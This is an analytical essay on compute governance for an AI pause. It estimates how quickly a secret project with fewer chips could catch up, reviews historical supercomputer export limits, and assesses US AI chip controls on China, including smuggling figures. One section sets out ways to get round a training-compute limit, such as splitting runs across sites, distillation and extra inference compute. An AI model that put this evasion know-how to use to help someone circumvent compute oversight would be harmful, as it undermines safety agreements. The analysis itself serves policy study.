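Suppose that the leading developers agree to stop at their current level, while someone else carries on in secret with fewer chips. The leaders' last model took C operations to train, and the requirement halves every H months. After t months, an equally capable model takes C × 2^(−t/H) operations. If the secret project has a share s of the leaders' compute, it reaches their level when this equals s × C, so

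t = H × log2(1/s)

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calculates how long a project with less computing power would take to catch up with the leaders in a 2026 essay on restraining AI, part of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He uses an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10 per cent of the leaders' compute would catch up in about 27 months, and one with 1 per cent in about 53. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time gives 17 to 47 months for the larger project and 33 to 93 for the smaller.

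Each tenfold cut in the secret project's share adds the same delay, because the formula is logarithmic. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, each cut adds 27 months. Inspectors who reduce the uncounted chips from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore double the delay from 27 to 54 months, but to add another 27 they would have to find nine tenths of the chips still uncounted.

The leaders' restraint makes catching up possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the leaders kept up that pace, a rival with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind, even with equally good algorithms.

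Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which is in Tennessee. At that share, catching up takes about 31 months with Ho and colleagues' halving time.

### Newer estimates are faster

Ho and colleagues looked only at the first stage of training and at models up to 2023. Developers have since greatly improved the later stages. In a second paper in 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing requirement falls about sixfold a year.

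Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets higher figures with a simpler method. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and about 60-fold in a weighted average. Scher's overall estimate, which also considers other studies, is 20-fold.

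As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took roughly a tenth as much compute to train and did better on the tests.

The latest overview, Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The table applies the formula to all four estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
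|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 8 months (5 to 14) | 27 months (17 to 47) | 53 months (33 to 93) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 4.6 months | 15 months (7 to 40) | 31 months (14 to 80) |
| Scher, December 2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.8 months | 9 months (5 to 40) | 18 months (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months | 12 months (7 to 40) | 24 months (14 to 80) |

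On the newer central estimates, a pause would last between a third and three fifths as long as Carlsmith's figures suggest. But the ranges are very wide, and the estimates aren't independent, because Ho worked on three of the four. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and they can tune models to the tests that researchers use to compare them.

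A commenter on Scher's analysis objected that the results for different levels of capability ranged from almost no progress to a 19,000-fold fall in a year, depending on which models Scher included. Scher reran the numbers without two models that the commenter blamed. The median stayed at 16-fold and the average dropped to 44-fold. Scher then forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year and the commenter forecast about 13-fold, so they disagreed about the method more than about the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower figure, Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold a year.

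These estimates measure how quickly others reach a level that somebody has already reached. That is usually easier than advancing beyond it, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's answers. If the frozen models are safe, catching up with them does no harm in itself. The danger comes when the secret project goes further. If a dangerous model would take k times as much compute as the frozen ones, the time becomes H × log2(k/s). Nobody knows k, but if it were 10, a project with a 1 per cent share would need 80 months at the eight-month halving and 36 months at Epoch AI's best guess. It would probably take longer, since the project would have no better model to imitate once it had passed the frozen ones.

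### Falling prices measure something else

The falling price of AI seems to belong in the table too. Scher cites an OpenAI estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. Scher also cites an Epoch AI analysis that found declines of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year for three levels of capability.

These figures describe the price of running a finished model. That price falls when chips get cheaper or when companies accept lower profits, neither of which reduces the number of operations needed to train a model. Developers can also use more compute to train a small model that will be cheap to run, which lowers the price but raises the training requirement.

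Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After limiting the analysis to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. Price affects how many people can use a leaked model, but putting 40 into the catch-up formula would give a date with no clear meaning.

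### Would a limit on chips slow the algorithms too?

The catch-up formula assumes that research continues at the same pace during a pause. Carlsmith expects research to slow, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments.

Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about a sixth of the older design's compute at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and one other innovation whose advantage grows with scale, a better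 balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If that is right, a project with few chips would get less out of a good idea than the leaders did, and would also struggle to find new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a small run and multiplies it a thousandfold in a very large one. Researchers can discover this only by testing the method at many sizes, so a ban on big runs would keep everyone from finding some of the best ideas.

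However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment larger than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as big. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data was the reason. A limit on chips would do less to stop people from improving their data.

A secret project might also lack the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability, partly because they keep their methods private. A project with 10 per cent of the leaders' chips and methods a tenth as efficient would have 1 per cent of their effective computing power. But the study also finds that efficiency improved most well behind the leaders, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a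 factor of up to 8,000 over the period. A limit meant to keep older capabilities scarce would therefore lose its effect soonest.

### AI that speeds up the research

AI models now do some of the research themselves, which could shorten the halving time. The best outside evidence comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, from November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Lorica.

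If overall progress doubled while compute kept growing at its usual rate, algorithmic progress would have to more than double. In the earlier example, doubling turned a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If compute and algorithms normally contribute a factor of three each, and compute still contributes three, algorithms have to contribute 27, which is three normal years' worth. The halving time would then fall to a third, and a catch-up that used to take 27 months would take nine.

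Google DeepMind may be seeing a similar effect. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading AI laboratory. By late November DeepMind's new head was crediting the recovery of its Gemini models to AI that helps build its own successors, as the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技 reports in *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). A company's own account is weaker evidence than an outside assessment like METR's, so it is still unclear whether other companies are accelerating as Anthropic has.

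The effect of a pause depends largely on whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this case, holding both compute and the number of human researchers constant. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, but it also gives developers better automated researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough, because otherwise those tasks slow the rest of the work. Running AI must also come to take so little compute that the fixed supply of chips can support enough automated researchers.

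Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. For running efficiency, a return of 1 means that each doubling of accumulated research doubles the work that AI can do with the same chips. The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for taking over tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22). Progress accelerates without limit in 49 per cent of simulations. The catch-up formula is too pessimistic if either return is below 1, because research on a fixed stock of chips then eventually slows, and too optimistic if both are above 1.

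The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and for training new AI systems. A chip limit restricts both, so the odds of a runaway acceleration during a pause are probably lower than 49 per cent. They would be lower still for a small secret project, because it would have few chips to run automated researchers.

### Getting round a rule about training runs

Models can also gain abilities without more training by working longer on each question, as Daley and Barnett both warn. According to Ho's overview, early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer could therefore stay just below a limit on training and make up the difference when running the model. If a dangerous ability took a lot of this extra computing, the developer would still need a large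 cluster. Inspectors would probably be watching that cluster already, but they would have to check the models it was running as well as those it was training.

A rule that counts each training run separately also leaves out the compute used to train earlier models that the run learns from. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. DistilBERT's advantage disappears if the count includes BERT's own training. But a secret project doesn't have to repeat that training, because somebody else has already done it.

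A developer could also split one large run among many sites. In the earlier example, the 32,000 chips could be spread over 100 buildings, each with 320 chips and drawing only about 410 kilowatts. The sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, sending one byte per weight over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take more than two hours, so the developer would have to exchange updates rarely or compress them heavily. Researchers are working on ways to do this.

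Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Intelligence agencies could also search for the sites directly. Monitoring smaller clusters is the most straightforward option, but it brings many more ordinary businesses under inspection.

### When ordinary computers caught up

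The US government has tried to maintain a limit on computing power while the technology improved. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept fast computers from the Soviet bloc because weapons designers and code-breakers could use them. By the 1990s, officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Until early 1994, they treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration then raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS.

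New US export rules in 1996 sorted countries into four groups. American companies could sell nearly any computer to close allies and almost none to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. A group between these extremes included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, but the limit for military and nuclear buyers was 2,000.

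The limit of 7,000 MTOPS came largely from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study led by Seymour Goodman. It argued that an export limit makes sense only if it lies between the speed of machines too common to track and the speed that important military work requires. The study predicted that machines too common to track would reach 7,000 MTOPS by 1997, so any lower limit would soon be unenforceable.

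In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. The next year Congress required companies to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to countries considered a security risk. The president had to justify any increase in this threshold and wait 180 days before it took effect. By 1999 a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to exceed the threshold, and Apple made an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

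| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the difficult group |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. Buyers could also link cheap machines into a cluster faster than any single computer they were allowed to import. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because of this clustering. Officials replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006 and have repeatedly raised the new limit too.

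Officials raised the limit because they could no longer control computers below the new one, not because weapons design had become less sensitive. American designers had done much of their work on computers slower than a 1999 desktop, so the speed a new nuclear state might need was far below the limit.

An AI limit would come under pressure both because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls and because the compute that people own grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms into one rate of growth, and a secret project's gains would combine in the same way. Suppose that such a project starts with a 1 per cent share and doubles its chips each year. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the project catches up in 32 months, compared with 53 if it adds no chips. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year,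 it catches up in 18 months instead of 24.

The export limits also had the handicap that a weapons laboratory could do useful work on one imported machine, which might look like any other office computer. An AI agreement would not have this handicap at first, because a leading AI model still needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. A violator therefore needs far more computing power than ordinary customers own, but that gap closes quickly.

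### Years or decades

Carlsmith thinks that by controlling compute, a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years. Pauses of several decades look much more doubtful. The main obstacle is that governments can't easily detect secret research on algorithms in rival countries, so each might continue its own even if all of them would prefer to stop. Monitoring strict enough to rule out secret research would itself be frightening.

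Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict research for a pause to last more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This is conceivable because few people can advance the most capable models. The monitoring would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if AI took over their work.

Whether a pause lasts months or years depends partly on how many chips escape the inspectors. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, the pause would last only a year before a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute caught up. With 1 per cent, the pause would last two years, or longer if a dangerous model lay well beyond the frozen level or the pause slowed research. Carlsmith's figure of a few years is therefore plausible only with good control over the chips or slower progress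 than Epoch AI expects.

Governments could also tighten the limit as algorithms improve, and Carlsmith suggests building this into the agreement from the start. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a limit that begins at 32,000 chips would have to reach a single chip after about four and a half years to keep that capability out of reach. If the requirement halves every eight months, this would take about ten years. Neither trend is certain to continue that long, but well before the limit reached one chip, inspectors would be dealing with universities and small companies. Carlsmith adds that the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

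## What have the export controls on AI chips shown?

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Nobody else has tried to withhold computing power on this scale, so these controls are the main real-world test of compute as a chokepoint. They test only part of the idea, because they are meant to slow one rival, while a worldwide limit on training would have to stop everyone.

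### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls, which restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically the same chips as the restricted A100 and H100, with slower connections to other chips.

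BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the H20's arithmetic speed at about 15 per cent of that of the H200, a leading Nvidia chip of the time. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, so it runs trained AI models well.

The United States then repeatedly reversed its position on sales to China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China. A rule in January 2026 allowed such sales case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips.

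A second reversal concerned Chinese companies outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this made it possible for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips for use abroad, and that it is unclear how many they bought. On 31 May 2026 BIS announced that such sales needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement had formally been in force since November 2023.

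Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies there.

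"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 chips would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for ordinary business but not enough to train a leading model.

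Congress may tighten the controls. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding stricter chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

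### How many restricted chips reached China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. ChinaTalk's central estimate is lower, at 452,000, with a similarly wide range. Both drew on an earlier CNAS study, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

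Public allegations of chip smuggling alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of it reached China. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

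Epoch AI estimates total chip smuggling from known cases, so it has to guess what share of the total those cases represent. It assumes about a quarter but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the total more than any other part of the diversion estimate.

Nvidia used to say it had found no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that people were smuggling computers containing the chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after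 its sale, but provide no way to do so.

How serious this leak is depends on what the controls are for. A leak of this size would defeat a worldwide ban on large training runs. In the earlier example, a forbidden run needs 32,000 chips, so 660,000 would be enough for about 20 such runs at once.

Slowing a rival is a less demanding aim. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips added about 19 per cent to the computing power that China would otherwise have had. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that rate 19 per cent is about two months' growth. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's total, as Epoch AI estimates, they added a little over four months' growth.

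### What China makes for itself

Chinese companies have made AI chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, according to ChinaTalk, and Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of them. Some of these chips may not have been made in China. *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips*, a forum post, says that Huawei's best available chip, the Ascend 910C, probably came illicitly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

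The post rates the 910C at 60 per cent of an H100's performance, while ChinaTalk's conversion implies 77 per cent. Both figures may overstate how well the chip performs in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

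The controls on chipmaking equipment have probably held China back more than anything else. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, this has left SMIC stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which TSMC introduced in 2018.

CFR deliberately uses generous estimates of Huawei's chip production, rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. A more moderate estimate for 2026, which the forum post takes from CNAS, is 390,000 H200-equivalents. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them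 between July and September 2026. Google therefore received about five times as much computing power in three months as Huawei was expected to make in a year.

Past forecasts have underestimated Chinese chipmaking. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes that SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 with older machines, which experts had not thought possible. It also cites reports that Huawei is testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine and hopes to use the technology for large-scale production in 2027. If that works, CFR's forecast will soon be out of date.

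### How the two countries' stocks compare

ChinaTalk adds up everything that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
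| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated it from how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same figure. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's stock, roughly five times as much as all of China can use, but some of what they own is rented to Chinese customers and is therefore counted in both figures.

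CSIS projected a smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. But it counted every chip equally, and American chips are faster on average. It also argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the leaders. CSIS thinks China can do this while the largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips, but not once a single model requires millions of them. If so, the controls would have their greatest effect several years after they began.

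Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the table. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. But the AI company Moonshot apparently uses them this way. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prioritizes overseas providers.

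### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. It later measured gaps of four to seven months for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

These gaps may seem small for a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power, but they are about what one would expect. Suppose both sides improve at the same rate, and the leader has R times as much compute. If better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together multiply each side's effective computing power by g every year, the follower's lag in years is

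log(R) / log(g)

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress range widely, but threefold and tenfold a year are reasonable low and middle figures. Multiplying the two rates makes g 15 or 50. If R is 5, the lag is about seven months when g is 15 and five months when g is 50. These lags are rough because they are based on national totals rather than what individual companies use for training, and they ignore distillation, which helps the follower.

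By the same formula, tighter controls that halved China's computing power would lengthen its lag by only two or three months. To keep China two years behind, the United States would need over 200 times as much compute as China at the slower rate of progress, and 2,500 times as much at the faster rate.

Some companies would lose much more than the national average. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release were as big an improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. If each release instead made up all the ground lost since the last one, Moonshot would be only about three months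 further behind on average.

Moonshot made this forecast when the new rule was only days old, and chips are not the only reason for delays. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their models harder to distil, and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

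### How the nuclear suppliers did

The researcher Haydn Belfield has called the chip controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The nuclear non-proliferation regime also leaked badly. Nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls after India's nuclear test in 1974, forming what became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan bought many of the parts it needed from Western companies, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan's network was selling centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran, Libya and North Korea.

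Yet few countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Only three countries (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) have built their first weapon since the suppliers started to coordinate, and South Africa has dismantled its weapons. Libya bought from Khan's network for about six years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons program.

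Export controls do not fully explain why more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Most governments that considered building a bomb decided against it for their own reasons, which is why Kemp thinks equipment controls achieved less than people suppose. China badly wants advanced AI, so the chip controls have to work without such voluntary restraint.

The two systems also need different measures of success. A country that never gets enough uranium has no bomb, so one can judge the suppliers by counting nuclear states. A country with too few chips still has AI, only somewhat worse or later. Chip controls on China can therefore succeed only by delaying its progress, and the value of that delay depends on what the United States does with the time. A seven-month lead may matter to someone who wants to win a race, but it does little to stop superintelligence if American companies keep going, and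 the controls don't limit them.

### Do the controls bind, or only encourage substitutes?

Chinese companies' behaviour is good evidence that the controls limit their access to the chips they need. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that, or go to the trouble of renting chips in Malaysia, if Huawei could supply what they needed. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

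The other interpretation is that the controls delay China for a limited time and give it a reason to end its dependence on American technology. Kahn and Horowitz predict this, and China's response to the H20 chip supports their prediction. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, the Chinese government turned the chips away even though Chinese companies wanted them. This suggests that it would accept slower progress for a while to give Chinese chipmakers a market. CSIS describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from its entire supply chain, and expects China to look for algorithms that need less computing power.

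China had been trying to make its own chips for years before the controls. It adopted its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. Nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown if its customers had been free to buy the best Nvidia chips.

The evidence so far favours the first reading. Chinese chips are replacing some foreign ones, but if CFR is right, Chinese chipmakers are falling further behind Nvidia in total output even as they make more chips. American policy has also reversed more than once, so nobody has tested a consistent ban. ChinaTalk estimates that about two thirds of the computing power Chinese companies use comes from foreign chips that the rules either allowed or failed to stop.

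The controls on chipmaking equipment have held better than those on the chips themselves. Smugglers can hide chips in ordinary cargo, and anyone with a warehouse of chips can resell them. Extreme ultraviolet machines are harder to get around the controls because ASML is the only supplier, each machine weighs about as much as a large airliner, and the company's engineers are needed to keep it running. This chokepoint could disappear if Huawei's prototype leads to a working factory.
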